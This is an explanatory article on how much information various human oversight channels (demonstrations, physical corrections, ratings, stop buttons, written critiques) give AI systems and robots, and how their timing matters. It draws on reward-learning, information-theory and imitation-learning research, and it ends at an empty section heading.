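# How much human oversight channels tell an AI system, and when: demonstrations, corrections, ratings and critiques

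## What an oversight channel is and how a system learns from one

An oversight channel is a route by which a person's judgement reaches an AI system and changes what the system does or learns. Examples include showing a robot how to do a job, grabbing its arm, giving a star rating, pressing a stop button and writing a complaint. Designers rely on these channels because they can rarely write down in advance, as a formula, everything a person wants from a machine. Most of the research is called learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "feedback type" for much the same thing, a kind of interaction in which a person conveys some information about their preferences.

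### The robot and the cup

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a home robot that carries a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table. Its owner wants the cup to stay close to the table top on the way, but the robot does not track that distance.

The owner can communicate the wish in several ways. Before the robot does anything, the owner can give a demonstration by taking hold of its arm and guiding it through the whole carry, low over the table. Or the owner can let the robot set off, see the cup rise, and push the arm down, which is a correction. Once the cup has arrived, the owner can rate the carry four out of ten. Or the owner can tell the robot, "keep it near the table".

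The demonstration contains a complete path, including many details the owner didn't care about, such as the speed and wobble of a human hand. The push concerns one moment and one direction. The score covers the whole carry without singling out any part of it. The sentence names the one thing that matters but doesn't specify how near is near enough.

How much a push achieves depends on how the robot uses it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach, impedance control, in which the arm gives way while a person pushes but returns to its planned path when they let go, so they have to push again and again. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants, so a single push can change the rest of the carrying task.

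### What the robot is trying to learn

Researchers represent the owner's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a score. Each behaviour is a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task. For the cup, that is every position and movement of the arm from the cabinet to the table.

Much of the work in robotics builds the reward function out of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that the reward function can weigh, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from a person. The score is then a weighted sum:

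$$r(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_n\phi_n(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $r(\xi)$ is its score, $n$ is the number of features, $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the measured value of feature $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that feature's weight. In this set-up, the designers give the robot its features in advance and the robot has to work out the weights (Mehta and Losey, 2022, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

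A system's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider. In a case study in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a robot arm's hypothesis space contained 1,371 reward functions, each a different weighting of three features: the efficiency of its motion, its distance from the table and its distance from a person. An owner who likes cups kept low could teach that arm, since some of the weightings put a heavy weight on distance from the table. The robot in Bobu and colleagues' example takes account of the table only to avoid hitting it, so no setting of its weights expresses the owner's wish. Researchers call this condition misspecification.

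### Before, during and after the task

Mehta and Losey describe a factory worker who teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The worker first guides the arm through the whole job, then steps in when the robot attaches the leg at the wrong angle, and later ranks its attempts. The cup example follows the same order, with a demonstration before the task, a push during it and a score afterwards. A signal given before the task always arrives in time for the robot to use it, but it cannot respond to a mistake the robot has not yet made.

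The sentence can come at any point in this order. An owner who says "keep it near the table" beforehand must have foreseen that height would be a problem, while one who says it halfway through or at the end only needs to have watched.

Recommender systems and language models have channels at similar points. On the social network Threads, a user can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of some topic. The request shapes the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). On Facebook, a user can press "Show less" on a post while scrolling. This temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

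With language models, the nearest thing to the push on the arm is a message sent to an agent while it is working. Users of GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can type a new prompt mid-task to interrupt the agent or narrow the task. For feedback given afterwards, training usually relies on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider this a very limited way to give feedback and argue for a wider range.

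### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed one model for feedback as different as a shove, a numerical rating and a sentence of criticism. It treats each as a choice the person made from several possible actions. If people tend to choose what serves their goals, the choice is evidence about those goals.

The model must specify what else the owner could have done. Jeon and colleagues call this the set of options, and later work calls it the choice set. The set is explicit in a comparison, because the robot has shown the owner two carries, but implicit in a demonstration, where the robot assumes that the owner could have shown any carry.

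It also needs a grounding function to turn the chosen option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score trajectories but not sentences. The grounding function maps the sentence "keep it near the table" to every carrying trajectory that fits those words, all equally likely. It maps a push to a modified version of the planned trajectory, which keeps the same start and end points but bends smoothly to pass through the position the owner moved the arm to.

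The probability that the person picks a given option is then

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person picks option $c^*$, given that $r$ is their reward function and $C$ is the choice set. The grounding function $\psi$ maps an option to the trajectory it stands for, so $r(\psi(c^*))$ is the score of the chosen option's trajectory. $\exp$ raises $e$, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option $c$ in the choice set, which makes the probabilities sum to one. When an option stands for many trajectories, as a sentence does, their average score replaces the single score.

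The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. When $\beta$ is 1, an option is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores one point lower, and 7.4 times as likely as one that scores two points lower.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential shape. Suppose people settle for options that are good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability rules that fit this, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

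To learn from the choice, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is the probability that the robot gave to reward function $r$ before the signal, and $P(r \mid c^*)$ is the probability afterwards. $Z$ is a constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one over the hypothesis space. The update raises the probability of reward functions under which the owner's choice was likely and lowers the probability of the others.

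An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose the robot tracks distance from the table and considers just two possibilities, each at 50%. Either the owner cares about the table, in which case a low carry scores 1 and a high carry 0, or the owner is indifferent and both score 0. Let $\beta$ be 2. The robot shows one carry of each kind, and the owner picks the low one. An owner who cares would do so 88% of the time and an indifferent owner 50% of the time, so the probability that the owner cares rises to 64%. If the owner picks the low carry again, the probability rises to 76%.

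Suppose the owner instead demonstrates a low carry, and the robot assumes there were ten possible carries, one low and nine high. An owner who cares would demonstrate the low one 45% of the time, and an indifferent owner 10% of the time. One demonstration therefore raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the owner cares from 50% to 82%. This is a bigger change than two comparisons produce, because the robot assumes the owner passed over nine high carries rather than the one in each comparison.

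Applied to the cup, the choice sets and groundings of Jeon and colleagues look like this:

| Channel | What the owner could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two carries shown | The carry that the owner picks |
| Demonstration | Any possible carry | The carry that the owner shows |
| Correction | Any push on the arm at that moment | The planned carry, bent to pass through the new position |
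| Stop | Pressing the button or doing nothing | For the button, the carry so far and then standing still; for doing nothing, the planned carry to its end |
| Instruction | Any instruction within the robot's repertoire | All carries that fit the words, each equally likely |

The score out of ten is harder to treat as a choice. The closest case in Jeon and colleagues' work is simple reward and punishment. Earlier experiments had found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so the model treats a punishment as a choice of the expected carry over the actual one. *MAVRL* (2026), a more recent method for learning from several channels at once, models ratings separately. It divides quality into bands that can differ in width, because the step from four to five may mean more to a person than the step from eight to nine.

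Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) still use the choice model in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. But they treat a correction as a choice between two trajectories, the robot's own and the improved one. In the table above, the owner chooses among all possible pushes, and the push alone can't show which reading is right.

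### When the robot guesses the choice set wrongly

Jeon and colleagues warn that because nobody observes an implicit choice set, "we may get it wrong". Suppose that the owner in the demonstration above was sitting down and could not lift the arm any higher. The low carry was then the only one available, so an owner of either kind would have shown it, and the robot should have stayed at 50%. It went to 82% because its choice set included nine carries that the owner could not have made.

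Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated a person demonstrating a route to a robot on small grids where some squares held lava. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong guess about the choice set often did no damage, but some cases were very bad. When the best route existed only in the robot's version of the choice set, and the person also had options that the robot had left out, mean regret was 2.06, against 0.23 or less for the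 two most similar kinds of error. In one such case, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and showed the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes the robot assumed were available, this was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large assumed choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. That is sensible protection against the worst case, but the inference can still be wrong, as it was in the peanut and seated-owner examples, where the robot assumed too large a set. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the choice sets in their simulations at random, which they acknowledge is not how real people come by their options. The problem remains with language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still lists complete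 information about the menu of choices as a limiting assumption when a system learns from observed choices.

Even a correct choice set does not help the robot in the opening example, which has no feature for distance from the table. If it shows its owner two carries that differ only in height, both get the same score under every reward function it can consider. The formula gives each a probability of one half, so the robot learns nothing from the owner's answer. Anyone supervising such a robot therefore needs to know which channel carries the most information about the goal, which one arrives while there is still time to correct the carry, and whether any of them can convey a wish that the robot has no feature for.

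## Measuring how much a channel says and how late it arrives

We can compare the information in a push, a score and a sentence by measuring each in bits, a unit from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the parlour game Twenty Questions, a well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one thing among about a million. The example comes from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a review of how much information people take in and put out per second.

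Entropy is the amount of uncertainty, in bits, that someone has about a thing before finding it out:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the value $x$. If the robot assigns equal probability to its owner caring and not caring about the cup's height, its entropy on that question is 1 bit. At 90% confidence in either answer, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero.

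Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(R;C) = H(R) - H(R \mid C)$$

The bandwidth of one signal is $H(R) - H(R \mid C)$, where $R$ is the owner's reward function and $C$ is the signal. $H(R)$ is the robot's uncertainty about $R$ before it receives the signal, and $H(R \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Swapping $R$ and $C$ does not change the result, so a signal cannot carry more information about the goal than its own entropy, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits for a signal with $N$ possible values.

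### The most each channel could carry

That limit gives every channel a ceiling:

| Signal | Possible signals | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two results | 2 | 1 |
| Score out of ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of four results | 24 | 4.6 |
| Stop button during a 50-step carry | 51 (any step, or never) | 5.7 |
| Demonstration of 50 steps, four possible moves at each | $4^{50}$ | 100 |
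| Critique of 50 words | see below | about 250 |

Jeon and colleagues model a stop as a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone, which would be 1 bit. The figure in the table is higher because the timing of the press is also informative.

Counting every possible string of letters would overstate the information in a critique, since most strings are not English. The information depends on how well a reader can predict each letter from the ones before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated roughly 1 bit per character, compared with a maximum of 4.8 bits for 26 letters and a space. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, got a similar figure from a language model's predictions on 925 stories posted on Reddit. At 1 bit per character and five characters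 per word, a 50-word critique contains about 250 bits.

This is a typical value, not a strict maximum, and it may be somewhat high. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that text keeps getting more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. A reader of a critique has usually just seen the work it discusses, so the critique may be more predictable to them and carry less information.

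### How much of it concerns the goal

Most of those bits can be unrelated to what the owner wants. Zheng and Meister ignore whether a typist strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the text comes out the same. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) makes the same point about pressing a key slightly harder. The owner's demonstration has a lot of this variation. A wobble at step 12, for example, uses some of the 100 bits but reveals nothing about the owner's preferences.

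In the earlier example, the owner is equally likely to be caring or indifferent, so there is only 1 bit to learn. A comparison between a low and a high carry supplies 0.13 bits of it on average. The demonstration, chosen from one low carry and nine high ones, supplies 0.12 bits, far below its ceiling of 3.3.

A low demonstration raised the robot's estimate to 82%, while a low pick in a comparison raised it only to 64%. But the average for demonstrations also has to include high ones, which the robot expects 72% of the time and which lower the estimate only to 38%.

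Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this average, called expected information gain, to decide which kind of feedback to ask for next. For a channel with choice set $C_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r, C_i)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C_i)\,P(r')}\right]$$

The numerator is the choice probability from the earlier model. The denominator is the probability the robot assigns to the same choice before it knows which reward function is right, so it sums over every $r'$ in the hypothesis space. The ratio is large when a choice fits one reward function much better than the rest. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions the robot considers possible, weighted by its current belief $P(r)$, and over the choices a person with each reward function would make.

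The expected gain therefore depends on what the robot already believes. For the comparison that gives 0.13 bits at even odds, it falls to 0.03 bits once the robot is 95% sure that the owner cares. It is 0.02 bits if the robot is 95% sure that the owner is indifferent, even if the robot is wrong and badly needs the answer. The average also covers only goals in the hypothesis space, so the expected gain is zero for the robot with no feature for distance from the table.

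### What rater disagreement costs

People also make mistakes, and the formula needs an estimate of how often. Researchers who train language models usually measure how often two raters agree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time.

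Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, that either is equally likely to be, and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability $q$, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means

$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $q \approx 0.16$, an error in about one label in six. The information in a label is the 1 bit of a perfect comparison minus the uncertainty that the errors add:

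$$1 - H(q) = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

So an error rate of 16% removes almost two thirds of the information.

A label carries much less information when the comparison is hard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. By the same calculation, those labels carry 0.23 and 0.49 bits. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. That would be 0.83 bits if their errors were still independent, but they hardly can be after a discussion.

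The same work allows a rough test of whether errors are independent. Labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labellers raised this to 77%. If everyone erred independently and at the same rate, the majority should have reached 78%. The assumption therefore holds up well for random errors, but the test cannot detect a bias that everybody shares. If all the labellers and researchers preferred longer summaries, they would agree more often, and the calculation would overestimate how much information their ratings carry about quality.

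Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in taste, which the calculation wrongly counts as error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had originally found one answer just slightly better. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters would remain even if they all had the same tastes.

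Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistency was biased in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. If errors are biased in one direction, collecting more labels makes a wrong answer look more certain. The figure of 0.36 bits per label is therefore best read as an estimate under favourable assumptions.

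Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a general limit from the weakness of human judgement. In Cao's model a person first turns what they want into a private judgement and then turns the judgement into a visible signal, and the signal can carry no more than the narrower of the two stages lets through. If $M$ goals are equally likely and the signal carries at most $K$ bits, the system's average loss is at least

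$$L\left(1 - \frac{K+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

where $L$ is the smallest loss from acting on the wrong goal. With 1,024 possible goals and a 4-bit signal, the average loss is at least half of $L$.

Cao concludes that adding labels cannot get a system below this floor. But the bound treats the feedback on a goal as a single signal of fixed capacity, and repeated signals about an unchanging goal do add up. The owner's second comparison, for example, took the robot from 64% to 76%. The limit is much harder to overcome in the first stage. If the owner has never noticed that high carries drip on the carpet, they can label a thousand carries without teaching this to the robot.

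### Bits per minute of a person's time

A long critique also takes longer to give than a quick comparison. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. They calculated the information rate by multiplying syllables per second by the entropy of a syllable, given the one before it in the same word. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster, and the average rate across the languages was 39 bits per second.

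Zheng and Meister estimate a much lower rate of useful output, about 10 bits per second, for activities as different as typing and playing the video game StarCraft. They consider 39 bits per second too high for speech because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. A narrator reading English at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit. Even 10 bits per second is a high estimate for a critique, because it is the rate of an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. The typist could copy 50 words in 25 seconds, but someone writing a critique also has to think of the words.

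In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to answer simpler questions, judging whether words were positive or negative. They then simulated annotators, using sentiment scores from real people, to find how many answers a system needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Question | Ceiling in bits | Seconds to answer | Answers needed | Ceiling per minute | Total minutes |
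|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 14 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 28 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 24 | 55 |

Ranking is almost seven times as efficient as labelling per answer, but less than twice as efficient per minute, which makes it about as fast as picking one word from four. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' own estimates of information per second are higher for ranking than for the other methods, and highest for ranking ten words at once, but they also found that the savings in time were smaller than the savings in questions.

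Judging a piece of professional work can take most of a morning, far longer than judging a word. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, had experts compare finished work from models and from people. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. By the earlier calculation, the choice alone yields about a third of a bit. The experts also wrote detailed justifications. When nearly all the effort goes into reading and checking, a few more minutes of writing could add hundreds of bits, so asking only for the preferred version leaves most of what the expert worked out unrecorded.

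### Few bits per attempt, and whether it matters

A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method usually used to train models on ratings and comparisons. When a language model learns from text, it predicts each next word and then receives the right one. If the model gave that word a probability of $p$, the word carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write tens of thousands of words before it receives one reward. If that reward only marks success or failure, and the chance of success is $p$, the reward carries $H(p)$ bits on average, which is never more than 1.

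The gap between demonstrations and right-or-wrong feedback is widest when the model rarely succeeds. If the right answer is a single word and the model has one chance in 100,000 of producing it, showing it the word supplies 16.6 bits. Telling it whether its own guess was right supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong. At even odds both methods supply 1 bit, but a model trained by reinforcement learning may have to write a very long answer before it receives that bit.

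The usual reply is that a few relevant bits can be more useful than many irrelevant ones, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) have evidence for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They point out that a worked example doesn't show which of its parts matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to learn the phrasing along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times. The features that help tend to appear in attempts with higher rewards, and the effects of the other features average out.

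Morris and colleagues tested this by limiting how much a model could change. They started with a language model that had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and scored 76% on a set of school maths problems. They then trained only 13 new parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, while imitation of worked solutions raised it to 83%. Imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

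The experiment is strong evidence that the reward signal was concentrated on what mattered. It is weaker evidence about learning from people, because a program supplied the rewards by checking answers exactly. The model could also solve most of the problems before this training, and Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have met similar problems in earlier training. Thirteen parameters may therefore be enough to bring out an existing ability but far too few to teach a new one.

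*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates the same point about relevance with an even simpler operation, picking the best of eight finished training runs. This choice introduces at most 3 bits of information but can correspond to a large difference in score. The number of bits limits how many possibilities a signal can distinguish, but it doesn't measure how much depends on distinguishing them.

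### What changes with timing

None of these measures accounts for when the signal arrives. A score of four out of ten has the same number of bits whether it arrives while the cup is still moving or after the cup has spilled.

A late signal can only improve later carries, whereas a stop or a push can also rescue the current one. Jeon and colleagues point out that a stop is also evidence that whatever the robot was about to do would have scored very badly.

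A signal given in advance can prevent harm too, but it cannot respond to the robot's actual mistakes, so most of a demonstration's 100 bits may describe parts of the task the robot would have got right anyway. A similar mismatch affects language models. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes a finding that models that do better after supervised training on prepared examples can end up well behind weaker ones after reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the difference between those examples and the situations the models met later.

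Even when a signal responds to a real mistake, the robot has to work out which part of the carry it refers to, a problem called credit assignment. If one bad step out of 50 spoiled the carry, the robot needs 5.6 bits to identify it. The score out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so it could not identify the step even if the owner used it only for that. The robot has much less to work out from a push because it knows when the push happened.

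A corrective push also comes slightly after the fault that prompted it. Zheng and Meister report experiments in which people pressed the key that matched a flashing light. As the number of lights grew, people's reactions slowed, at a rate of about 5 bits per second. At that rate, choosing among eight directions to push (3 bits) takes 0.6 seconds. An arm that takes ten steps a second moves six steps in that time, so the robot should look for the fault slightly before the push.

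Designers can recover some of the missing detail afterward. Jeon and colleagues imagine asking a person to pick out the best stretch of a finished trajectory. A 50-step carry contains 46 possible five-step stretches, so the person's choice gives up to 5.5 bits about where the best one is. For language models, *Why Code, Why Now* points to process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only its result.

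A hypothetical case shows how an early bit can outweigh many late ones. A robot is about to carry a full cup of coffee high over an open laptop, and unless somebody intervenes, it will spill the coffee into the keyboard, which would cost $200 to repair. One owner has a stop button. They halt the arm and carry the cup themselves, which takes $2 worth of their time. The robot learns only that this carry was bad, so the owner has to do the same on every later one. Another owner has no button but writes a 50-word critique after the spill, after which the robot makes every carry perfectly.

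After 20 more carries, the owner with the button has lost $42, and the owner who sent a critique of about 250 bits has lost $200. The totals are equal when the number of additional carries reaches 99, and after that the critique is cheaper. If the cup had spilled on a bare table and cost $2 to wipe up, the critique would have been cheaper from the second carry. An owner with both channels could stop the arm and then explain why for little more than $2, but only if they were watching when the cup began to rise.

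## Demonstrations given before the task

After the owner guides the robot's arm through a low carry, the robot can copy the recorded movements (imitation learning) or look for a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning).

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, designers split the recording into pairs, each with a situation and the action the owner took in it. They then train the robot to predict the action from the situation. This produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in any situation. The method is convenient because it needs no reward function. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that tasks such as grasping are often easy to demonstrate but hard to write a reward function for.

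A robot with no feature for distance from the table can still keep the cup low over the table used in the demonstration by copying the recorded arm positions. Over a table 20 centimetres lower, the same positions would leave the cup 20 centimetres too high.

A reward function that includes the right feature carries over better, because the robot can plan a new movement that scores well at the new table. Ng and Russell set out the problem of finding such a function in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

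### One demonstration, many explanations

This example treats the kitchen, seen from the side, as a grid two squares high and four wide. The bottom row is just above the table, and the top row is level with two shelves, one at each end. The cup moves one square at a time, and here the robot does track its height. One owner only wants a short carry, so every move has a penalty of 1 point. Another also wants the cup kept low, so a move that ends in the top row has an extra penalty of 2 points.

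| Task | Route | Score for "short" | Score for "short and low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | Straight along the bottom, 3 moves | −3 | −3 |
| Table to table | Up, across and down, 5 moves | −5 | −13 |
| Shelf to shelf | Straight along the top, 3 moves | −3 | −9 |
| Shelf to shelf | Down, across and up, 5 moves | −5 | −7 |

Both owners move the cup along the bottom when it starts and ends on the table, so a thousand demonstrations of that task could not show which owner wants the cup kept low. A single demonstration of moving it between the shelves could show this, because only that owner would take the longer route.

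Some of the ambiguity can never be resolved, because doubling every score leaves the best route unchanged, and a reward function that gives every route zero is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard these cases as superficial and concentrate on ambiguity that a new environment can resolve. In their grid example, someone always takes the shortest route to a square x, sometimes passing through a square y. That person may value only x or both squares. Moving the walls can reveal which, for instance if the person settles for y when x is far away.

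Amin and Singh also simulated agents on grids of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10. The best method that used a single environment still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. If researchers could design environments freely, the number of environments they needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of squares. Amin and Singh concede that this much freedom is unrealistic in their general case. An owner can't rebuild a kitchen at will either, but can demonstrate the carry at a few different tables.

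How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will do next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically which differences between reward functions remain hidden even with unlimited data. It treats the ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A robot that only carries cups across one table can safely have the wrong explanation of the demonstrations, but the mistake shows up when somebody asks it to use the shelves.

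### What early arrival costs

Because a demonstration is given before the robot attempts the task, it covers only situations that the owner's own actions led to. If the owner never lets the cup swing towards the cabinet door, the recording doesn't show how to recover when it does. One small error can put the robot in a situation the demonstration didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

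Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the robot's, and $T$ is the number of steps. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the robot would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations in the teacher's runs. The chance that the robot ever departs from the teacher is at most $T\epsilon$, and a departure can add at most $T$ to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

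With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes, or one at every step. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be one. Doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound, although the number of mistakes can never exceed the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this cap in the formula.

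In the worst case, a robot always gets the first of 100 steps wrong but copies the other 99 perfectly whenever someone places it on the owner's path. Its average error rate is exactly 1%, but when it acts on its own, it leaves the path immediately and may get all 100 steps wrong. If the 1% risk is instead the same at every step and the robot never recovers from a mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example in which a second mistake can cancel the first, and the formula for that example gives about 29.

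Later work has qualified the bound in both directions. Foster and colleagues proved that the loss need only grow in proportion to the length of the task if the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator can represent the teacher's policy and uses the same rule at every step, and training penalises the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the teacher, once the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

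But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such guarantees depend on matching the teacher's actions exactly, which is feasible for chess moves but not for joint angles. They proved that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. This can happen because the robot doesn't know exactly how its surroundings respond, and an action that steadies one possible system can destabilise another that fits the same demonstrations.

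In their simulations, committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, as did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations can also reduce it. The exponential growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, so neither formula predicts how a particular robot will do. In interactive imitation, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the teacher supplies the right actions for situations the robot itself reaches, so the teaching no longer finishes before the task.

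The robotics company Physical Intelligence still treats compounding errors as a practical obstacle. According to its *π\*0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but making it succeed every time is very hard. When the company added corrections and practice, successes per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

### Very large demonstration sets

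Another response is to collect more demonstrations, so that fewer situations are unfamiliar to the system. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes large-scale collection on robots as prohibitively expensive and reviews attempts to learn from videos of people instead.

Xiaomi's robotics team avoided much of the cost by having people do everyday tasks with handheld grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, then on roughly 10,000 hours of data that came mostly from robots. To measure the effect of data quantity, the team trained versions on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a 20,000-hour set. Errors in predicted actions fell as the data grew, and they fell more than when the team enlarged the model. After further training with less than ten hours of data per task on average, the full system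 succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for an earlier Physical Intelligence model.

Another company, Generalist, reports higher reliability on simpler tasks. Its *GEN-1* model, released in 2026, averaged 99% success on tasks where earlier models achieved 64%, using one hour of robot data per task. The Robot Report says that *GEN-1* had first learned from half a million hours of real-world data, and that for some tasks a robot would need a success rate above 99% to be useful. At 99%, a robot that carried ten cups a day would fail about once every ten days.

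Newer models can also go beyond the tasks in their data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a system that got a new type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot. Generalist's later GEN-1.5 accepts a recorded demonstration as a prompt. IoT Tech News reports that the model was given separate recordings of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and taking money out of it, and that it joined them into one action and added recovery movements that were in neither recording.

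These results weaken the objection that a robot won't know what to do in situations its teacher never demonstrated, but they do much less to resolve the ambiguity of demonstrations. A hundred thousand hours of other people's housework can teach a robot how to hold a cup steady, but not whether its owner wants the cup held close to the table. The owner still has to supply that information, and a single demonstration used as a prompt leaves the same explanations open.

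### Showing and doing

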